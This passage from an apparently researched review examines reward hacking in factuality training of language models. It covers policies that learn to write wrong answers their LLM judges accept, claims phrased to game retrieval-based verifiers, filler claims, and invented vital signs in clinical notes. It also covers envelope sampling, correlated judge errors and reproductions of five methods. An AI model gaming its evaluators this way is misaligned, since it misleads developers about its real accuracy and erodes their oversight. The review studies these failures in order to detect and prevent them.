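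The collapses under the weakest judges are different because the judge's reward probably caused them. With the correctness reward, the 0.5B policy still solved 32% of the held-out problems at step 150, compared with 9% under the 1.5B Qwen judge and 2% under the 1B OLMo judge.

With the 3B judge and the 0.5B policy, accuracy on the training rollouts rose from 24% to 39%, which could have given a false impression of progress. These rollouts are random samples, and the policy had mostly learned to give its most probable answer more consistently, but that answer was right about as often as before.

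### Which exploits does retrieval close?

Neither Wang nor Kenton and colleagues tested a judge with search, so what follows is inferred from how factuality judges work. Retrieval should make these judges harder to fool in one important way, because a retrieved page can contradict a false date however confidently the model states it. Wang's judges had only the solution itself to go on.

Claim extraction should also help, because the verifier then receives a bare statement instead of a persuasive paragraph. This step would probably remove any remark that impersonates the judge. A verifier that checks the whole answer at once, as in Binary RAR, has less protection.

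A model can still fool a judge that checks claims against retrieved pages. Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in London in 1792 and moved to Paris later that year. A verifier might find "1792" and "Paris" in the same passage and accept the false claim that she published the book in Paris. VeriScore also uses each claim as a search query, so the policy could learn to phrase claims so that the search returns pages that agree with them. If many websites repeat a myth, a search returns pages that support it. Retrieval also doesn't prevent filler claims, because they are true, and a contradiction check accepts any invented claim that the retrieved pages don't mention.

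In factuality training, the policy can increase its reward without fooling the judge by leaving out claims in which it has low confidence. It can't do this on a GSM8K problem, which requires a number. This may be why the gains in consistency on news summaries held up when people checked them. Once the policy has dropped most of its low-confidence claims, exploiting the judge should become a relatively more effective way to increase reward.

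Zhou notes that a judge's acceptance rate also can't exceed the true accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so a policy that makes few errors leaves little room for inflation. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the policy was already right 89% of the time, and training it against its own verdicts produced no inflation. Long biographies leave much more room, since most of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies lacked support before Binary RAR training.

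### Stronger judges

As the Qwen judge grew from 1.5 to 3 and then 7 billion parameters, the fooled fraction for the 0.5B policy fell from 0.98 to 0.82 and then 0.37. The 7B judge still ended up accepting 47% of wrong answers. A stronger judge slows the exploit and limits how far it goes, but doesn't prevent it.

More training data for the judge brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied reward models trained on M comparisons between answers. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

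$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence that training allows. If the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the improvement by only about 25%.

Changing how the judge works may help more than making it larger. Zhou told a Qwen3-4B judge to recompute each solution before giving its verdict, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers that a policy had learned to write. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the policy's answer, it accepted 1.2% of them. But the judge must be able to solve the problem. In the coding experiment, this step made the smallest judge slightly worse.

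A factuality verifier could similarly answer "When did Wollstonecraft die?" from the retrieved pages before seeing the claim. KLCF's checklist has some of the same advantage, because it exists before the policy writes its answer. But Zhou tested only answers that a rule could match exactly, and many claims in a biography can't be matched that way.

Kenton and colleagues instead added a critic to help the judge. The same model played both policy and critic, and the critic was rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with a reward based on known answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Without a word limit, though, the critic learned to exploit the judge by writing at length.

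### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score a policy achieved at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from that model sooner, much like early stopping, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. The higher KL coefficient in the Binary RAR experiments probably had a similar effect.

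A weak penalty might have made little difference in Wang's experiment. The 3B judge's fooled fraction reached 0.3 when the 0.5B policy had moved only 5 to 7 nats from its starting point. At Binary RAR's lower coefficient of 0.001, moving that far would reduce the reward by at most about 0.007. A coefficient of around 0.05 would be needed to cancel a reward gain of 0.3, but it would also discourage real improvement.

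Early stopping requires knowing when accuracy has peaked. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy without the critic, its accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. They point out that they could identify the peak only because they had the correct answers.

General benchmarks, such as those Tong Chen and colleagues monitor, can reveal lost skills, but a policy could keep those skills while learning to invent details that the verifier accepts. A small set of factual questions with known answers would check for this more directly, although it would miss gradual changes. On Wang's 200 held-out problems, for example, the standard error was about 3.4 points, so a five-point fall could easily be due to chance.

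### Why is a second judge weak assurance?

Suppose two judges each accept 10% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. If they share most of their mistakes, 8% might get past both, and the second judge catches a fifth of what the first one misses. A policy rewarded by both judges can then learn to produce more of the false claims that both accept.

Zhou measured this overlap after training Qwen3-4B with DPO on its own verdicts. The policy answered GSM8K problems with its usual reasoning suppressed, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the answers from one run to judges from two other model families. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted. The fourth row is the product of the first three, which is the share that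 all three judges would accept if their mistakes were independent.

| Judge | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three, if mistakes were independent | 24% | 47% |
| All three, measured | 44% | 55% |

In the first round, the judges' tendency to make the same mistakes almost doubled the share of wrong answers that got past all three. By the second round, almost half of the wrong answers would have got past all three even if the judges' mistakes had been independent, because each judge was accepting a larger share of them. This was true even of Llama and Gemma, which had played no part in training.

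The model still learned to fool the judges when it was rewarded only for answers that all three accepted. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, had no role in the reward, but the share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Wang found less transfer between judges. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely fooled a 3B Llama judge, but those that fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges sometimes fooled it. Perhaps stronger judges make fewer mistakes that are unique to them, and the mistakes they still make are ones other models make too.

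Evaluating with a different judge can therefore expose some exploits, but a model that scores well may still be using others. In factuality work, the training and evaluation judges may also share a procedure, as they did for the three-part reward, or a search engine that returns the same mistaken page to both. Human readers who search for their own evidence, or questions with known answers, provide a more independent check.

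### Choosing what people should check

Periodic human audits would cost far less than labelling every rollout. At Min and colleagues' price of $4 per biography, checking 100 answers every 250 steps of a 2,000-step run would cost $3,200. If a fault affects 3% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The answers must come from the current policy, since a fault that training has made common may have been almost absent from the starting model.

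An audit helps most if it leads to a better judge. The curve that Gao and colleagues found gives a theoretical estimate of how much fresh labels might help, assuming that every new reward model follows the same curve as the first. If people provide new labels and developers retrain the reward model in each of k rounds, the final gold score would be b·d·log k higher than with a single round. At the distance d where a single-round run peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the improvement of one.

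*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) considers which answers people should label when they can correct the judge only once, before the main training. A random sample of the starting model's answers can miss rare faults that training will make common. As in the analysis of Binary RAR, optimal training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's reward and β is the KL coefficient. When β is 0.25, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds by 55, so a type of bad answer that makes up 1% of the starting model's output could grow to 36%.

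Their method, envelope sampling, looks for such answers in advance. It considers a set F of reward functions close to the current judge and the policy π_f that training on each one would produce. An answer's chance of selection for labelling is proportional to the highest probability that any of these policies gives it:

$$\rho^*(x) \propto \max_{f \in F} \pi_f(x)$$

Researchers can train a trial policy against the uncorrected judge, sample its answers, and keep the less probable ones more often than the typical ones. They then collect labels for this sample, use them to correct the judge, and train the real policy.

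In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes and gave credit for vital signs, such as blood pressure, even if the model had invented them. Only 1.6% of the starting model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a random sample of eight notes had about a 12% chance of including such a note. Dandapanthula and colleagues used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions, then trained the model with DPO. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8% when the eight labelled notes came from the starting model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

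A second experiment used trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. The model initially agreed with the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. After correction with 256 ordinary labels, optimizing against the judge still gave an error rate above 33%. With 256 envelope labels instead, the error rate was 2.1%.

The evidence is promising but limited. Another language model, not a physician, labeled the clinical notes and graded the results. In the trivia experiment, the model chose between only two answers, and Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the effect of training instead of actually training the model. The theory also assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which is usually impossible to verify. A factuality team using the method would need an extra training run to produce the trial policy, and people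 would have to check that policy's claims against evidence the judge hadn't seen.

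## Do the reported gains hold, and does online training beat offline training?

Online training needs a judge fast enough to score answers as the policy generates them, and it gives the policy thousands of chances to produce answers that the judge scores wrongly. These drawbacks are worth accepting only if online training produces better models than offline training on stored answers. Two research groups have trained the same models both ways, and both report that online training worked better. Other researchers later rebuilt five factuality methods, some online and some offline, and found hardly any gain from either kind.

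### Two comparisons that favour online training

For their offline run, Xilun Chen and colleagues collected ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions and measured every answer's precision with VeriScore. For each question, they kept the two answers that differed most in precision, if the difference exceeded ten percentage points and the lengths were within about 10% of each other. Without the length rule, the more precise answer would often be the shorter one, and DPO would train the model to write briefly. About 3,700 questions produced a usable pair.

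DPO and GRPO started from the same fine-tuned model and ended with almost the same average precision, 67.8% for DPO and 68.1% for GRPO. Each was ahead on three of the six benchmarks. GRPO did better on general answer quality, as judged by GPT-4o, which preferred the GRPO model's answers to the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons, compared with 37.8% for the DPO model's. GRPO had the higher win rate on every benchmark.

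Tong Chen and colleagues built their DPO pairs in much the same way, from eight answers per prompt. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the most precise of the eight. The table shows the average hallucination rate on long answers (lower is better) and the AlpacaEval score (higher is better).

| Training | 8B: hallucination rate | 8B: AlpacaEval | 4B: hallucination rate | 4B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
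| None | 61.9 | 54.7 | 66.2 | 41.7 |
| Offline, fine-tuning on the best answer | 60.9 | 55.7 | 63.8 | 41.2 |
| Offline, DPO | 53.4 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 38.4 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 43.0 |

Binary RAR reduced the 8B model's hallucinations almost three times as much as DPO did, with a slightly smaller drop in AlpacaEval. The gap was wider on short questions, where DPO reduced the 8B model's wrong answers by 3.4 points and Binary RAR reduced them by 33. Chen and colleagues suggest that DPO did poorly because even the preferred answers in its stored pairs contain errors, which stay in the training data however much the model changes.

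Online training may also be better at teaching a model to abstain. If the model rarely says "I don't know", few of the stored pairs used for offline training will include that answer. An online run also starts with few such answers, but each update that favours them makes them more common in the next batch, so later updates have more of them to reinforce.

### Separating the training method from the reward

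In Xilun Chen and colleagues' comparison, the two runs also differed in what they rewarded. DPO's preferred answers were chosen on precision alone, whereas the GRPO reward also included relevance. A fairer comparison for DPO is the GRPO run that rewarded only precision, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Of the 16.6 points between DPO and the main GRPO model, 5.7 are associated with online training and 10.9 with the relevance term.

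Even the 5.7 points are uncertain because they come from one run of each kind. When the online reward combined precision with detail, the win rate was 36.9%, slightly below DPO's. Changing the online reward therefore affected the win rate more than switching from offline to online training did.

Offline training can reward helpfulness too. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on two sets of DPO pairs. One set favoured answers that followed the instruction well, and the other, used only for questions that called for facts, favoured answers with higher precision. A model trained only on the factuality pairs won 40.8% of comparisons with a model trained only on the instruction-following pairs. Training on both sets raised the win rate to 51.7% but lowered biography precision from 47.1% to 44.9%.

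That is a gain of 10.9 points in win rate and a loss of 2.2 points in precision. In the online experiment, the relevance term also raised win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by 1.6 points. The models and their opponents were different, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the similar results suggest that most of the quality attributed to online training was available offline. Choosing the DPO pairs with the same reward that GRPO uses would test this directly. This is possible because a judge can score stored answers for relevance as easily as new ones.

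Tong Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for online training, because their DPO pairs and one of their online rewards both relied on VeriScore. For the 8B model, DPO and Binary RAR differ by 15.9 points. Switching to online training with the VeriScore reward accounts for 12.8 of these points, and changing the reward to Binary RAR accounts for the other 3.1. For the 4B model, the same two changes account for 11.8 and 9.2 points.

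But the online VeriScore run also lowered the 8B model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures general quality, by 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 for DPO. For this model, online training seems to have optimized the same flawed score further, increasing both the benefits and the side effects. The 4B model fits this explanation less well, because online training lowered its AlpacaEval score by only 1.2 points more than DPO did.

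The studies also differed in the amount of training. The VeriScore run scored 128,000 new answers over 1,000 steps of 128 rollouts each, while DPO made four passes over one stored pair per prompt. Xilun Chen and colleagues' online run had only about 16,000 rollouts, an eighth as many. This may be why online training clearly beat DPO on factuality in the VeriScore study but only matched it in theirs.

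### Whose answers, and at what cost?

Part of the argument for online training is that a model learns best from its own answers. Lin and colleagues tested this with biographies written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. The model's precision was 39.1% when it wrote from memory and 55.4% when it could consult retrieved documents. Fine-tuning it on the biographies written with retrieved documents lowered its unaided precision to 35.7%, even though those biographies were more precise. Fine-tuning on the ones written from memory lowered that precision only to 37.9%.

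DPO widened the difference. Training on pairs of the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised precision to 41.6%. When the preferred answer was written with documents and the rejected one from memory, precision fell to 23.5%, with 35 wrong facts per biography. Lin and colleagues conclude that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to state unfamiliar things in general, with or without any basis.

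All these runs were offline, so they support training on the model's own answers but don't show that the answers must come from the current version of the model. A compromise between offline and online training is to train on a batch of pairs, collect new answers from the updated model, and repeat.

Online training also needs more hardware at once. Xilun Chen and colleagues ran DPO on 16 H100 processors. GRPO used 40, eight of them just to generate rollouts, and the judge used another 32, for a total of 72. The offline run needed more verdicts, 40,000 (ten answers to each of 4,000 questions) compared with 16,000 for the online rollouts. But researchers can run an offline judge before training, on whatever machines are free, and reuse its verdicts to try another rule for choosing pairs.

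### Rebuilding five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. FLAME and FactAlign train offline, while KnowRL, the three-part reward and FAITH train online.

FLAME applies the lesson about unfamiliar facts to ordinary chatbot training. Its supervised stage uses the model's own answers for questions that call for facts and human answers for everything else. The DPO stage uses the two sets of pairs described above. Lin and colleagues report that this raised biography precision by 5.6 points over standard training, with a win rate of 51.2%. Standard training had reduced the precision of the 70B model's biographies from 53.1% to 42.3%, so FLAME, at 47.9%, recovered about half of the loss.

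FactAlign, which Huang and Chen introduced in 2024, labels single answers as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs, and does the same for each sentence. It collects new answers from the model between rounds of training, so it is the compromise just mentioned. An answer counts as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, where

$$F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

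P is factual precision, S is the number of supported claims and K is a target number of claims. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.40. With a target of 20, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.48.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train on trivia and science questions with known answers, so their method is not free of human labels. They sample six answers to each question and sort the question into one of four knowledge states. The model "has the knowledge" if at least one of the six is correct, and it is "honest" if all six mean the same thing. The prompt then includes a description of the state, and the reward is

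$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer is correct}] + u(s)$$

where u is +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the state s. At answer time, another model looks up passages in Wikipedia and corrects the draft.

Amatya and colleagues followed each method's own set-up as far as the released code and data allowed. The table compares the published changes with those they measured, in percentage points.

| Method | Measure | Published | Rerun |
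|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | biography precision, compared with standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FactAlign, retrained | F1@100 on LongFact | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| Three-part reward | biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH, without looking things up | accuracy on questions the model knows | +1.2 | +0.3 |

None of the five reproduced in full, though for different reasons. FLAME's improvement in factuality was about half as large as reported, and its win rate was 37.7% instead of 51.2%, so the claim that it doesn't reduce helpfulness did not hold. The original reward models were never released, so Amatya and colleagues had to substitute their own. They also had to use a newer judge, and either change could explain the lower win rate. KnowRL's gain was real only in the sense discussed earlier, because the model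 had learned to refuse most questions.

FactAlign did better than its row suggests. The retrained version left out a set of general-purpose preference data, and Huang and Chen also found a slight fall when they tested without that data. Their released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from, which raised precision from 67.5% to 73.0%. This gain from offline training is among the better-confirmed ones in the study.

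FAITH's published gain was about ten points with the Wikipedia lookup and 1.2 without it, so most of the gain came from checking sources at answer time. In the rerun, which left out the lookup, the model never refused a question, although it classed 17% to 56% of questions as unknown, depending on the dataset. The reward formula may explain this, because u depends only on the question's state and so adds the same amount to every answer to that question. A refusal earns no more than a wrong answer, and a guess might be right. The supervised stage also trains the model to give the correct answer even to questions it has marked as unknown.

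### One model, one set of tests

The published results are hard to compare because each paper used its own model, questions and judge. Amatya and colleagues therefore used all five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave each resulting model the same tests: writing about 490 biographies, answering about 250 fact-seeking requests (Alpaca-Fact), and answering two sets of short questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA.

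All figures in the table except the claim counts are percentages. The F1 column uses a target of 20 claims and counts only claims that a language model classified as relevant. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA is calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Biographies: F1, relevant claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | TruthfulQA: correct |
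|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 41.6 |
| FLAME (offline) | 10.6 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign (offline) | 11.7 | 34.3 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 3.2 | 15.5 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL (online) | 11.3 | 28.1 | 29.1 | 58.2 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 |
| Three-part reward (online) | 10.1 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 5.2 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| FAITH (online) | 0.4 | 37.4 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 95.1 | 17.0 |

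The starting model is an ordinary finished chatbot, so "untrained" here means without factuality training. No method improved on it much, and KnowRL made biographies noticeably less precise.

On SimpleQA's short questions, the model trained with the three-part reward gave slightly more correct answers than the original, but its wrong answers more than tripled because it abstained half as often. Accuracy alone would not show this increase, which came from the supervised stage rather than the online one. After the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning, the model already gave wrong answers to 53.0% of the questions, and its TruthfulQA score had already dropped. The supervised examples teach the model to write long, reasoned answers, which seems to have made it less likely to decline to answer.

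Two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. The biographies from the three-part reward had a relevance-filtered F1 of 34.2%, compared with 32.5%. FAITH's precision on relevant claims was 37.2%, compared with 28.3%, but the model achieved this by hardly writing anything.

After FAITH training, the model's biographies averaged three words, down from 274. The supervised stage alone caused this drop by training the model on the short answers that come with trivia questions, and the reinforcement learning didn't undo it. Amatya and colleagues consider long answers a fair test because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general way to improve factuality. However, Dong and colleagues define the task as short answers to factual questions. The biographies show that the method doesn't transfer to long answers, but they aren't evidence that it fails at the task it was built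 for.

### Did training produce the filler?

In the rerun of the three-part reward, 36% of biographies contained at least one filler claim, and some contained little else. A first run had left out the relevance term. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, a model from that run said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. Another answer described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead of Rangi Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

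Amatya and colleagues treat this as reward hacking. Their evidence shows that the reward can favour filler, but not that training produced the filler. Across the methods that write long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, and the three-part reward was at the bottom of that range. Llama was already padding its answers before training, and this short training run hardly changed that. The untrained model averaged about 1.4 filler claims per biography and the trained one about 1.1. On Alpaca-Fact, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4.

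### Was there enough training to tell?

A gain as large as the 21 points published for biographies would have stood out on the common benchmark. Either such gains depend on the original set-up, or the reruns didn't train the models enough to produce them.

The second explanation is plausible for the three-part reward. Xilun Chen and colleagues updated all of the model's weights over roughly 3,700 steps. The rerun had only 400 steps, about a tenth as many, and trained a small adapter, which is a set of weights added to the model while the original ones stay frozen. The average reward rose by just 0.014, far less than it varied between batches. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a much smaller gain than the published one, and they say the result only limits how much improvement to expect from a tenth of the training, not from the method in general.

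The short online stage can't explain the whole difference in results, though. In the original study, supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the same released examples, but precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. Their trained model also left out the required reasoning format in 17% of biographies and 40% of Alpaca-Fact answers, so unlike the published model, it often answered without reasoning first. Something about the set-up or the scoring must also have differed.

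The FLAME model on the common benchmark departed from the original's main principle, that a model should learn facts only from its own answers. Its supervised stage reused answers written by Llama-2-70B, not by the Llama-3.1 model being trained. The pilot experiment had shown that ignoring this principle can increase errors.

Scoring every model's answers with every method's reward also suggests that training was weak. If training had optimised the reward, each model should at least have beaten the untrained model on its own method's reward. FLAME's model scored slightly lower than the untrained model on FLAME's reward, and KnowRL's model scored about the same as the untrained model on KnowRL's. The three-part model scored higher on its own reward, but only because the other models' answers lacked the required format and received −1.

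Whether online or offline, the training after supervised fine-tuning changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three, and none of these changes was significant. Amatya and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage settles the format and length of answers and leaves the later stage little to change. These small changes weaken the finding that online and offline training perform alike. If neither had much effect, the experiment can't show which is better when training does have one. The five methods also differ in their rewards and data, so a difference between the online and offline groups would have been hard to interpret.

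Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. They also didn't include Binary RAR, which has the largest reported advantage over DPO. Binary RAR had mixed results as a baseline in *Only Say What You Know*, discussed earlier.

A cleaner experiment would train the same starting model with DPO and GRPO, using the same reward and the same number of judge verdicts, with several runs of each. It would also collect new answers for the offline runs once or twice, to show how fresh the data needs to be.

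### How much do the settings of the evaluation matter?

Amatya and colleagues also changed the evaluation while keeping the models' answers fixed, and the table shows how much the scores shifted. For comparison, the four methods that produce long answers differed from the untrained model by at most seven points in biography precision, and three of them differed by less than 1.5 points.

| Setting changed | Effect on scores | Effect on the ranking |
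|---|---|---|
| Evidence: the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search | biography precision falls by about 20 points | FLAME and the three-part reward move above the untrained model |
| Target K: from 5 to 29 claims | the untrained model's biography F1 falls from 44.2% to 33.1% | same order |
| Relevance filter added | precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact | small changes |
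| Judge for short answers: an open model instead of GPT-4o | the untrained model's TruthfulQA accuracy rises from 41.6% to 46.6% | small changes; the two large drops remain |

K usually comes from the median number of claims across the models in a study, so a model's score depends partly on the other models. The low value of 5 came from a group that included five versions of FAITH, which gave very short answers. The answer with 12 supported claims out of 30 would have an F1 of 0.57 at K = 5 and 0.41 at K = 29.

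A change that shifts every model's score by about the same amount barely affects comparisons within a study. The choice of evidence matters more because it changed how the models ranked. The model trained with the three-part reward wrote slightly less precise biographies than the untrained model when the evidence came from web search, but significantly more precise ones when it came from Wikipedia. The method's one significant gain on the common benchmark also depends on the target number of claims. Adding the method's own rerun to the group of models used to set the target would have raised it from 20 claims to 23, and at 23 the gain is no longer significant.

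Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Before any factuality training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a biography precision of 25.9% in Xilun Chen and colleagues' evaluation and 35.1% in Amatya and colleagues', although both used VeriScore. The biographies covered different people, which may account for some of the gap. For FactAlign, the same model's scores shifted by about 19 points on a version of the LongFact questions regenerated in 2026.

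Scores can also vary enough between repeated evaluations to hide a small gain. When Amatya and colleagues evaluated one model twice on 64 prompts, its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include 2.7 points, their first estimate of FactAlign's gain. They could confirm the gain only when they scored both models together on the same 190 prompts, with the same judge and search results.
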